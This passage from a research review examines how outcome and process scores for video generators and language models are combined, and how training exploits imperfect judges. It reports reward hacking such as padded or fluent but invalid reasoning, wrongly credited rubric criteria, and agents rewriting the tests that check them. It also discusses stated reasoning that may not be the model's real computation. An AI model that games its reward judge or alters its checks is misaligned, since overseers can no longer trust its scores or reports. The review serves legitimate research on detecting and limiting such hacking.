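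The process score helps most when the visible result is least informative. Among the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code as intended, it raised AUC by 0.103 over cost. Of those with an above-median process score, 42.0% were useful, compared with 17.2% of the rest. This subset is the part of the study closest to the maze problem, because all these attempts look successful and the evaluator wants to know which ones really are. The gain in AUC was 0.110 for attempts by the smallest agent, whose visible results were the least informative, and about 0.01 to 0.02 for the two larger agents.

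The way evaluators combine the process ratings also matters. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave five ratings and an overall mark out of 100. The overall mark added 0.030, while the simple average of the five ratings added 0.050. A process term can therefore lose useful information before it enters a composite.

A process score can look better than it is when the judge also sees the outcome. When Yan and colleagues told the 32-billion-parameter judge the visible result, the AUC of its score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831. But the score's gain over a baseline that already included this result rose only from 0.050 to 0.056, so most of the improvement came from counting the outcome twice. Showing the judge the real fix made no clear difference. In WorldReasonBench, the model that answers the process questions also sees how the clip ends, so s_dyn might partly repeat the outcome too. Wu and colleagues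 don't test for this.

Yan and colleagues' results support including a process measure in an evaluation if the judge is good enough, but they don't support any particular penalty. Their statistical model estimates the weight of the process score, while Score_PR fixes the exponent at 0.2. The evidence also comes from one kind of programming task, and two of the seven repositories supplied 91% of the useful tests. Even there, the score was more helpful for flagging doubtful work than for choosing the best of several attempts at the same task, where it made almost no improvement.

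### Good rankings and good targets

Both studies score finished work. Wu and colleagues didn't train any of their eleven entries to raise Score_PR, and Yan and colleagues' agents never received the process judge's ratings. Whether a penalty deters outcome-hacking therefore remains untested.

The aesthetics rating ranks the eleven entries almost perfectly, but if a developer trained a generator to raise that rating alone, the clips could become prettier without the car getting any better at staying in the corridors.

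Video researchers have begun to train generators on scores from automatic judges. Li (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, fine-tuned a judge on human labels and reports that training to maximise the judge's reward noticeably improved world modelling. To find out whether a process penalty helps, developers would need to train the same generator twice, with and without the penalty, and have people check the full clips.

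## What happens when systems are trained or selected on outcome plus process

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) made this kind of comparison in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using small language models and arithmetic problems. They trained the same model with different rewards and used a program, rather than people, to check the steps.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' problems, the model must work out how many public high schools a fictional city has, which first requires calculating several other quantities, such as the total number of schools in a second city. Software builds each problem from a known network of quantities, so the researchers know every step a correct solution needs. Their checker accepts a step if it uses the right earlier quantities and gets the right value. The process score is the share of required steps that pass.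 A model has hacked the outcome if it gives the right final number after skipping a required quantity or calculating one from the wrong inputs.

The models have 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then trained them by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to each problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They compared these rewards:

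- Outcome only: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Weighted sum: α × outcome + (1 − α) × process, with several values of α.
- Gate: the outcome reward, but only if every required step passes.

The test problems had 15 to 20 operations, more than any in training. Adding process verification to the reward raised the share of fully correct solutions, meaning those with the right answer and every required step correct, by 4–5%. Zhang and colleagues consider weights of 0.2 for outcome and 0.8 for process the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning. They report further substantial gains from the gate and also found fewer structural errors in the reasoning.

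This is good evidence that process rewards can work, but the checker that supplied the reward also scored the test, so there was no judge outside the training loop. That matters less than it would with a language model as judge, because the checker compares each step with a known solution and is hard to exploit. Still, it is unclear from the 4–5% gain whether the models got more answers right or only stopped using faulty steps to reach answers they already got right.

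The task also suits process rewards unusually well. The final answer is one of the required quantities, so a solution with every step right almost always has the right answer. In a maze clip, by contrast, a car can make only valid moves and still run out of time.

### How much weight it takes

Under a weighted sum with outcome weight α, a wrong answer receives a higher reward than a right one if its share of valid steps is higher by more than α/(1 − α). When α is 0.2, that margin is 25 percentage points. A right answer with half its steps valid scores 0.6, while a wrong answer with 80% of its steps valid scores 0.64, so training favours the wrong answer.

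At an α of 0.5 the margin reaches 100 points, so a right answer never scores lower than a wrong one, however bad its reasoning. The process term then only affects the ranking among right answers and among wrong answers. This is still useful if the model already produces some valid solutions, because those score higher than the hacked ones. If it doesn't, hacked solutions score highest in the group and training reinforces them.

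### Rewarding models for using the evidence

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, tested a weighted sum on larger models and more natural tasks. They trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to find the best explanation for a set of observations. In one test question, a man called Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling. A model rewarded only for correct answers answered that Brad had wished on a shooting star, and invented its reflection in the water. A model trained with the composite reward gave the right answer, that he had made a wish with a penny.

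The reward is the plain average of three scores. A program gives the first, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, gives the other two, coverage and directionality. Coverage is the share of details in the observations that the reasoning connects to its explanation. Directionality is 1 if the reasoning goes from evidence to explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. The outcome has a weight of one-third, so a wrong answer with perfect process scores gets twice the reward of a right answer with process scores of zero.

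Training with the composite reward also improved accuracy. On 11 tasks that Salimi and colleagues kept out of training, models trained this way scored an average of 2.7 points higher than models trained with a correctness-only reward and 7.4 points higher than untrained models. The composite reward gave the best result for every model on every task. These gains don't depend on the process judge, because the tasks have known answers.

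Some of the gains are very small. On medical exam questions, the smallest model improved from 37.50% to 37.75%, which is probably a single question, since the spacing of the scores suggests the test had 400 questions. The 44 comparisons also come from only four models, so they aren't independent. But it would be surprising for all 44 to point in the same direction if the process terms did nothing.

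Salimi and colleagues also trained two of the models with one process term at a time. The table shows the average accuracy gain over the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Reward | Weight on the outcome | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 5.91 | 3.77 |
| Correctness and coverage | 1/2 | 6.37 | 4.29 |
| Correctness and directionality | 1/2 | 6.26 | 3.93 |
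| All three | 1/3 | 8.15 | 7.31 |

Either process term alone adds about half a point or less, while the two together add 2.2 and 3.5 points. Salimi and colleagues conclude that coverage and directionality complement each other. That may be true, but using both terms also raises the total weight on process from one-half to two-thirds. Only above one-half can a well-argued wrong answer score higher than a badly argued right one. A fairer test would give a single process term two-thirds of the weight and keep the outcome at one-third.

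The choice of training problems mattered more than the process terms. Rewarding only correctness lowered the two models' scores by 0.8 and 1.7 points when they trained on general reasoning problems, but raised them by 5.91 and 3.77 points when they trained on explanation problems.

### Did the reasoning improve?

Salimi and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that was not used in training, to score the DeepSeek model's reasoning on ten of the held-out tasks.

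| Measure | Untrained | Correctness only | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the evidence | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Directionality (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Comparisons of different explanations, per solution | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Appeals to what is typical or likely, per solution | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Rival explanations refuted, per solution | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
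| Changes of direction after spotting an error, per solution | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Hedging words and phrases, per solution | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

Training on correctness alone made three of the seven measures slightly worse and the other four better, which suggests that outcome rewards don't always damage the process. The composite reward improved all seven, including the last five, which it didn't reward.

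The last five measures are counts per solution, so a model can raise them by writing more. Salimi and colleagues had decided against rewarding self-correction and hedging because a model could fake self-corrections and hedge too much. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the increase in these five measures reflects better reasoning. Salimi and colleagues also point out that the training judge and the test judge are both language models making the same kind of judgement, and recommend human evaluation.

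Neither process term measures whether the steps are valid, so a model could get full coverage by connecting every detail to its explanation through false claims. Directionality can also penalise sound reasoning, because assuming a cause and checking what follows from it is a normal way to test a hypothesis. The prompt for one of the seven training datasets tells the model to do this, but the directionality judge's instructions call it a core logical flaw. A model that follows the prompt may lose reward for doing so.

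The accuracy gain may also come partly from a richer training signal rather than from less hacking. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers in a group, and Salimi and colleagues use groups of four. If all four answers are right, a correctness-only reward gives the model nothing to learn from, but the process terms still separate the four solutions, so the model keeps learning. The DeepSeek model's largest gain over correctness-only training, 9.2 points, was on a task about where characters in a story believe an object is. Salimi and colleagues included this task as a control that doesn't involve finding explanations, so a general benefit from the extra signal seems plausible.

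### Penalties in medical question answering

Explicit penalties have given more mixed results. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The models had to put their reasoning in one marked section and their answer in another. Bin Tarek and Beheshti wanted to prevent two shortcuts: stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and writing the reasoning outside the section meant for it. Their reward is

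R = 1.0 × answer reward − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer reward is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula omits the case of a right answer in the wrong format, although the text implies that it gets no reward. The omission is strange because the penalties are meant to deal with right answers that lack proper reasoning.

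The early-answer penalty applies when a program that compares meanings rates the reasoning section as similar enough to phrases such as "the correct answer is". This penalty is at most half a point. The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

In theory, penalties of this size could be enough to stop a model from stating its answer early, because doing so doesn't make the answer more likely to be right and so gains the model little. The table compares models trained with and without the penalties, all with the same fine-tuning and an answer-based reward. The health questions come from a different benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

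| Model and test | Accuracy, without and with penalties | Violations, without and with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, medical exam | 41%, 42% | 11%, 6% |
| Llama 3.2, health questions | 20%, 15% | 32%, 36% |
| Qwen2.5, medical exam | 34%, 40% | 23%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5, health questions | 19%, 19% | 45%, 20% |

With 200 questions per test, only Qwen's reductions in violations are clearly larger than chance. Llama's changes in either direction could be noise. Before any fine-tuning, Llama violated the rules on only 3% of the exam questions, so training without penalties seems to have caused most of the violations that the penalties then reduced.

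The violation rate comes from the same detectors as the penalties, so it shows that the models learned to satisfy the detectors. In a separate check with several detection thresholds, violations were 13% without the penalties and 2% with them. Almost all of this difference came from text in the wrong place. The rate of early answers was 1% or less even without the penalty, so this check provides very little evidence about the shortcut that most resembles outcome-hacking. The reward does not penalise bad medical reasoning if it appears in the right section.

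Bin Tarek and Beheshti did use judges from outside the training loop, but their results don't settle the matter. Two language models, GPT-4o and MedGemma, scored answers to 50 questions, and the researchers reported how well the two judges agreed. Their reward-hacking scores were uncorrelated for the penalised model and slightly negatively correlated for the model without penalties.

Fifteen people also compared answers from the penalised Llama and the original Llama, and preferred the penalised model's answers more than five times as often. This comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the fine-tuning. The statistics are also inconsistent. Bin Tarek and Beheshti report a chi-square value of 13.36 for 150 judgements, but a five-to-one preference would give at least 27.

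### Selecting without training

Developers can also use a composite score for best-of-n selection. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests this on mathematics, science and programming problems from seven benchmarks. Three language models wrote the candidate solutions, and a reasoning model judged them without any special training as a judge. It first estimated the probability that the whole solution was correct, then judged each step separately. The selector kept the solution with the highest value of

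0.5 × outcome score + 0.5 × process score

Mixing outcome and process scores goes back to work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022. The outcome score here is a prediction, because the right answer isn't available during selection.

Combining the scores gave higher final-answer accuracy than using either one alone. The paper also reports results for other weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best mix gave more weight to the outcome than to process, and accuracy fell once process had more than half the weight. Zhang and colleagues instead favoured process in their training experiment, giving it a weight of 0.8.

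The process score seems to act mainly as a tie-breaker. The judge often gives many candidates an outcome score of nearly 1, and the process score then picks out the ones with sound steps. Results from a simpler selector, which keeps only candidates with an outcome score above 0.99 and chooses the one with the best process score, support this explanation. It did almost exactly as well as the mix, and clearly better than the outcome score alone. It also takes less compute, because the judge checks the steps only for candidates that pass the first stage.

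For mazes, this would mean discarding every clip in which the car doesn't reach the red square, however good its route, and then choosing the remaining clip with the best route. If the car goes through a wall in every remaining clip, the selector still keeps one of them, unless it also has a minimum standard for the process.

The experiment measures only final-answer accuracy, which is a poor basis for choosing the weight on process. In the earlier maze example with 16 clips, rejecting every clip that crossed a wall more than tripled the share of validly solved mazes. But an evaluator who looked only at last frames would see success fall from 99.7% to 56% and conclude that the process check was harmful.

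Something similar may have happened here on a smaller scale. The paper describes a manual check of 90 solutions that had right answers but included a step flagged by a smaller judge. About 44% of the flagged steps contained a real error, though the model later corrected some of them. Rejecting a solution with a real error may lower accuracy and improve validity, but the results show only the loss of accuracy. The other flagged steps were false alarms, and rejecting those solutions lowers accuracy without improving validity.

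Selecting on process alone can give worse results than not selecting at all. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family solved 85.5% of a set of competition problems at the first attempt. When a process reward model of the same size chose among 64 attempts, the solve rate fell to 73.5%. A process reward model ten times larger brought it back to 85.5%. The combined outcome and process score reached 89.2% with only eight attempts. The test has fewer than a hundred problems and the combined score also used a different judge, so the gain can't be credited to the outcome term alone. But the 12-point drop shows that more candidates and a process score are not enough if selection favours answers that the judge wrongly scores highly.

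### Combining the steps

A process score combines the scores of many steps, and the way it combines them affects what training rewards. If each valid step earns one point, each wrong step earns zero, and the reward is the sum, a solution with four valid steps and one wrong step earns 4. Adding ten correct but pointless restatements raises the reward to 14 without fixing the error. Averaging is less vulnerable to this padding, but the score still rises from 80% to 93%. If the score is instead that of the worst step, it stays at zero until the model fixes the error.

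The two studies that directly reward process use another way to avoid rewarding padding, a fixed denominator, though they don't penalise it. Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of steps in the known solution and ignore any extra ones. Salimi and colleagues divide by the number of details in the observations. Evaluators can do this only if they know in advance what a good process must contain.

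Taking the minimum can penalise correct solutions, especially long ones, when the judge is imperfect. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps at random, a perfect solution with 10 steps passes 82% of the time and one with 40 steps only 45%. Training would then favour solutions with fewer and larger steps, which may be harder to check. In the reranking experiment, an average on a transformed scale gave better results than the minimum, which is common in earlier work.

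### Sums, gates and minima under training

The rules for combining outcome and process scores also behave differently when a generator can't yet solve the task. For example, in one failed maze clip, the car might reach the square but go through a wall, with 70% of its steps valid. In another, every step might be valid, but the clip ends before the car arrives. A clip that solves the maze properly would earn 1 under every rule in the table.

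| Reward for a single clip | Through the wall | Valid but unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 outcome + 0.2 process | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 outcome + 0.5 process | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Score_PR | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 outcome + 0.8 process | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Minimum of outcome and process | 0.70 | 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 |

If a group contains only clips like these, GRPO reinforces whichever kind scores higher. Under most of the rules in the table, including Score_PR, the generator would learn to go through walls. The minimum is one of the strictest rules for ranking finished generators, but it would have the same effect because it gives an unfinished clip zero. Only the sum with a process weight of 0.8 gives the honest but unfinished clip a higher score, and the difference is slight. If the process score also counted missing steps as errors, as Zhang and colleagues' does, an unfinished clip with 60% of the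 route would score 0.48, and the wall-crossing clip would again score higher.

The gate doesn't favour either clip, which removes the incentive to hack but also means that the generator learns nothing from the group. With six attempts per problem, 94% of groups contain no fully valid attempt if each attempt has a 1% chance of being valid, and 53% contain none if the chance is 10%. Training with a gate therefore requires problems that the generator can already solve some of the time.

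Zhang and colleagues trained on problems of this kind, just beyond what their models had already learned. In another part of the study they used much harder problems, and the reward stopped improving. Their good results with the gate may therefore not carry over to a generator like Wan2.2 on mazes that are too long for its clips. A developer could start with a sum that gives partial credit and switch to a gate once valid solutions are common enough to learn from.

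Lost accuracy was a limited problem in these experiments. Salimi and colleagues' sum gave process twice the weight of the outcome and still raised accuracy. The clearest loss came from reranking with too much weight on process, and part of that loss may have come from correctly rejecting hacked solutions. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's Llama model lost five points on the health questions, a drop that could be due to chance.

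The evidence that processes improve is weaker. Only Salimi and colleagues have clear results from a separate process judge, and that judge measured how models used evidence rather than whether their steps were valid. Only Zhang and colleagues compared training with a sum to training with a gate. Their test gives credit only when every step and the answer are right, which is almost exactly what the gate rewards, so the comparison favours the gate. A fairer comparison would use a process check that neither reward had used, and would include tasks in which a valid process can still fail to produce the right result. None of the four experiments involves video, where such cases are common.

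## How the check on the process itself fails

A process penalty only affects errors that the process judge detects. Zhang and colleagues' program could compare each step with a known solution, but most tasks don't come with one, so evaluators usually use a language model or vision-language model as the judge. These judges make mistakes on ordinary outputs, and they can make many more once a generator trains against them.

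### Errors between the frames

VIPER's judge gets still frames taken at regular intervals, so it misses any error that starts and ends between two of them. If a car takes a quarter of a second to pass through a wall, sampling one frame every two seconds has a 12.5% chance of catching it. Sampling one every half second raises the chance to 50%.

Li and colleagues scored Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 at three sampling rates. The joint score again requires both a correct ending and a valid process.

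| Frames per second | Veo process score | Veo joint score | Sora process score | Sora joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.7% | 28.2% | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 21.8% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 15.4% | 32.0% | 21.9% |

Veo's process score halves between the lowest and highest sampling rates, while Sora's barely changes. The two models have almost the same joint score at the lowest rate, but Sora leads by 6.5 points at the highest. The share of Veo's correct endings that follow a flawed process rises from 54% to 74%. Veo's score is still falling at two frames per second, so even that rate probably misses some errors.

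Li and colleagues don't explain the difference between the models. Sora's errors may last longer or leave traces visible in any later frame. In VIPER's maze task, the model has to draw a red line from start to finish, and a line drawn through a wall normally stays on the screen, whereas a car leaves no trace. Evaluators can therefore make some errors easier to catch by choosing tasks in which the path remains visible.

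The judge also seems somewhat inconsistent. One correct frame is enough to pass on outcome, so adding frames should never lower the outcome score, but Veo's falls from 61.5% to 58.9%. Sora's process score rises by a point between one and two frames per second, although every added frame is another chance to fail. Both changes could happen if the denser samples don't include all the frames in the sparser ones. Otherwise, the judge is scoring the same content differently, and differences of two or three points mean little.

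In WorldReasonBench, sampling more frames per second doesn't lower process scores. Wu and colleagues tested six closed-source entries at 2, 4 and 8 frames per second. Average scores on temporal questions were 26.5%, 28.1% and 27.3% respectively, and the average on questions about mechanisms rose from 30.1% to 36.0%.

The two benchmarks probably differ because their judges check for different things. VIPER's judge looks for any frame that breaks a rule, so missing frames hide errors. In WorldReasonBench, Wu and colleagues ask about particular events and tell the judge to answer only from what is directly visible, so missing frames can also hide an event that would earn a point. Sparse sampling therefore makes VIPER too lenient but can make WorldReasonBench too harsh on valid clips.

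### How well judges agree with people

A judge with enough frames still needs criteria for what counts as an error. Without task-specific instructions, VIPER's judge agreed with human experts only about 60% of the time. Agreement was generally above 90% when Li and colleagues gave the judge a rubric that described the type of task and its constraints, partly based on a reference solution.

That is a large improvement, but a judge with 90% agreement could still miss many errors. Only about a fifth of clips from the leading models pass the joint test. If people pass a similar share, a judge that failed every clip would agree with them 80% of the time. If the 10% disagreement consisted entirely of missed errors, half of the clips the judge passed would be flawed. That is the worst case, but missed errors matter most in training because the generator is rewarded for them.

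Judges that compare two clips have a different weakness, which is that they agree with people much less often when the clips are close in quality. Wu and colleagues' pairwise judge matched the human verdict on 89.1% of pairs whose human ratings differed by more than 1.5 points, but on only 47.5% of pairs within half a point. The judge can also declare a tie, so the 47.5% isn't directly comparable to the 50% expected from a coin toss. It declares ties less often than people do. According to the fitted models, two equally good generators would tie in about 13% of human comparisons but only 6.5% of the judge's.

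Training is likely to involve many close pairs, because GRPO compares attempts by the same generator, and these probably differ less than clips from a leading model and a weak one. A judge that ranks generators well may therefore give a noisy signal for improving any one generator.

Averaging over many comparisons tends to remove noise but not a consistent bias. The eight-frame budget, for example, favoured Sora's longer clips in the pairwise judge's ranking. It covers an 8-second clip at one frame per second but a 12-second clip at only one frame every 1.5 seconds. A generator trained on this judge's verdicts could earn more reward by spreading extra events over a longer clip.

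Different judges also share some weaknesses. Qwen3.5-9B, the best pairwise judge in the comparison, agrees with people on 76% to 78% of untied pairs in three of WorldReasonBench's four categories. In the fourth, which involves text, numbers and charts, it agrees on only 62%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also do worst in that category, so switching between these judges wouldn't solve the problem.

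### When training finds the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect judge. Each rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a medical or science question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met.

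They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They checked the results against a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were not used in the reward. On answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each field.

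With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising but the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
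| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was therefore wrong by the panel's standard. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The judge's mistakes could make up a rising share of new credits even if the model didn't get better at exploiting the judge. Once real improvement slows, there are fewer correct new credits, so the share of mistakes rises even if their number stays the same. Better evidence of harm comes from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

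Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A judge would make this mistake if it gave a car credit for following the corridor to the red square because the car reached the square. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic instead of the specific claim.

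These rubrics grade finished answers, not the steps of a solution, so the study doesn't test a process penalty directly. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, and the panel members are also language models that may share mistakes with the training judges. The large difference between the two judges under otherwise identical training is still good evidence that the judge's quality matters.

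### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can also apply its rubric correctly and still reward worse answers because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues separated this problem from judge error by having the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, both with and without the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

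On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The loss of factual correctness is hard to defend in medical advice, although the overall preference may be partly a matter of taste, since some readers prefer long, thorough answers.

The rubrics may have encouraged this by rewarding answers mainly for what they include. About 90% of the rubric weight was for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but unproven, since they didn't train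 a model with different weights.

A better judge helped here too. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 points with the weaker judge and 0.31 with the stronger one. But even in the best case, the science run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of questions when judging without a rubric.

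A list of required steps can have the same weakness in video. A clip could show every step on the list and lose no points for a second car that appears from nowhere. VIPER requires every sampled frame to obey the task's constraints, which protects better against such additions but covers only the constraints the evaluators thought of.

### Fluent steps with faulty logic

Process reward models are trained to score the steps of a solution, so they might seem safer than general-purpose judges. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack*, using open process reward models for mathematics from the Skywork and Qwen families.

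Tiwari and colleagues first tested the models on edited solutions, without training anything. Rewording a solution or changing its length should barely affect its score, and usually changed it by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were much less reliable when an edit broke the logic. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen gave some solutions the maximum penalty but left many others with high scores, and Skywork's penalties were weaker overall.

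Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style. This failure is much clearer than one would expect from the editing test, in which rewording existing solutions barely changed their scores.

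The two reward models also encouraged different kinds of bad solutions. Training on Skywork's scores led to elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training on Qwen's led to very short text that avoided errors by having almost no content. Qwen's score for a solution is that of its worst step, and a solution with no real content may have no clearly wrong step. A worst-step rule therefore also needs a check that the required steps are present.

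The reward in this experiment had no outcome term, so the experiment doesn't test composite scores. A term for the correct final answer would have lowered the reward for wrong solutions, but it might not have helped much here. If nearly all of a model's attempts are wrong, the wrong ones all lose the same amount, and GRPO would still favour whichever one best fools the process judge.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains why training can expose reward-model errors that a test on ordinary solutions misses. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model learns from only a tiny fraction of them. As training changes the generator, its text becomes less and less like those examples, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

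Judges also struggle with difficult mathematics when nobody has trained against them. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people spend more than 500 hours labelling the steps in leading language models' solutions to recent open-ended problems. They tested 29 judges, including process reward models, on the labelled steps, and most open-source judges did worse than closed-source ones. This matters for research on penalties because many academic experiments train with open judges, which are cheaper and easier to run.

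### Reasoning that didn't produce the answer

A language model's written reasoning may not be the computation that produced its answer. For example, a model might take an answer it memorised in training and write a derivation that leads to it. A process judge can reject the derivation if a step is invalid, but the text doesn't show whether the model used the steps.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment with prompts, when a model marked a step as derived, the panel could check whether it followed from the earlier steps, but not whether the model had reached it that way. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can remove those signs without stopping the misconduct.

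How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. But someone who reads the reasoning to predict how the model will do on new problems could be misled, because a model that remembered one answer may fail when the numbers change. In a maze clip, the evaluator usually cares about the visible movement. If the car stays inside the corridors all the way to the red square, it has solved the maze, even though the frames don't show how the video model chose the route.

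### Remedies

Programs that check the steps avoid many of these problems, because a confident tone can't make an invalid argument pass. Zhang and colleagues also got more fully correct solutions when they used such a program to reward models during training. But a program checks only what somebody has specified. For mazes, a program could track the car and compare its position with the walls in every frame, but it would need another rule to catch a maze that changes shape. Wang and colleagues also warn that agents can sometimes rewrite the tests that check them, so developers have to prevent agents from changing the checker.

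Sampling more frames clearly catches more errors in Veo's clips, but neither video benchmark tested it while training a generator. It also takes more computation. In WorldReasonBench, going from 2 to 8 frames per second raises the input for a five-second clip from about 4,500 to 12,200 tokens, the units of data that the judge processes. More frames don't help every judge, either. The largest Qwen judge agreed with people on 73.1% of untied pairs with about ten frames per clip and on 72.3% with four frames per second. If the sampling times are fixed, training might also favour clips whose errors fall between them. Choosing the times at random for each clip would make that harder without adding frames.

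A judge kept out of training can show when the training reward is no longer trustworthy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues that using the same family of judges for both the reward and the final evaluation is circular, and recommends evaluating with a different judge, human ratings or a verifiable result. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment supports this advice in actual training runs. With the weaker judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never signalled that training should stop, but the panel's score peaked much earlier.

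Such a judge detects hacking but doesn't prevent it, and repeated use can make it less reliable. If developers keep choosing whichever version of a model the outside judge scores highest, they also select for the judge's mistakes. The effect is much weaker than that of training on the judge's scores, but developers would still need a final check that played no part in those choices.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It is a simple way to decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a bad rubric, since a model can learn to follow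 a bad rubric as well as a good one.

Using a better judge for the reward itself has the most direct supporting evidence, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge and kept the rest of the training the same. The change greatly reduced wrongly credited criteria but did not eliminate them. Better judges also cost more, which is partly why developers still use weaker ones.

Panels are less well tested as a source of reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used theirs only for evaluation, and Ren and colleagues used theirs to count shortcuts. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models among the common ways to limit over-optimisation, but those score whole answers rather than steps. A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues' results are encouraging here, because Skywork usually detected the mismatched questions that Qwen missed, but Mahmoud and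 colleagues' two judges failed in much the same ways.

Developers can also change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't keep optimising for exactly the same list. It also compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. Leaving out criteria may make individual ones harder to exploit, but it can't add any that the rubric never contained. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

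These remedies are difficult to compare on ordinary tasks because nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge and train a model against it, so that they can identify when the model starts to exploit one. A similar test for video could use a judge that ignores wall-crossings shorter than half a second and measure how quickly a generator learns to make its crossings that short.
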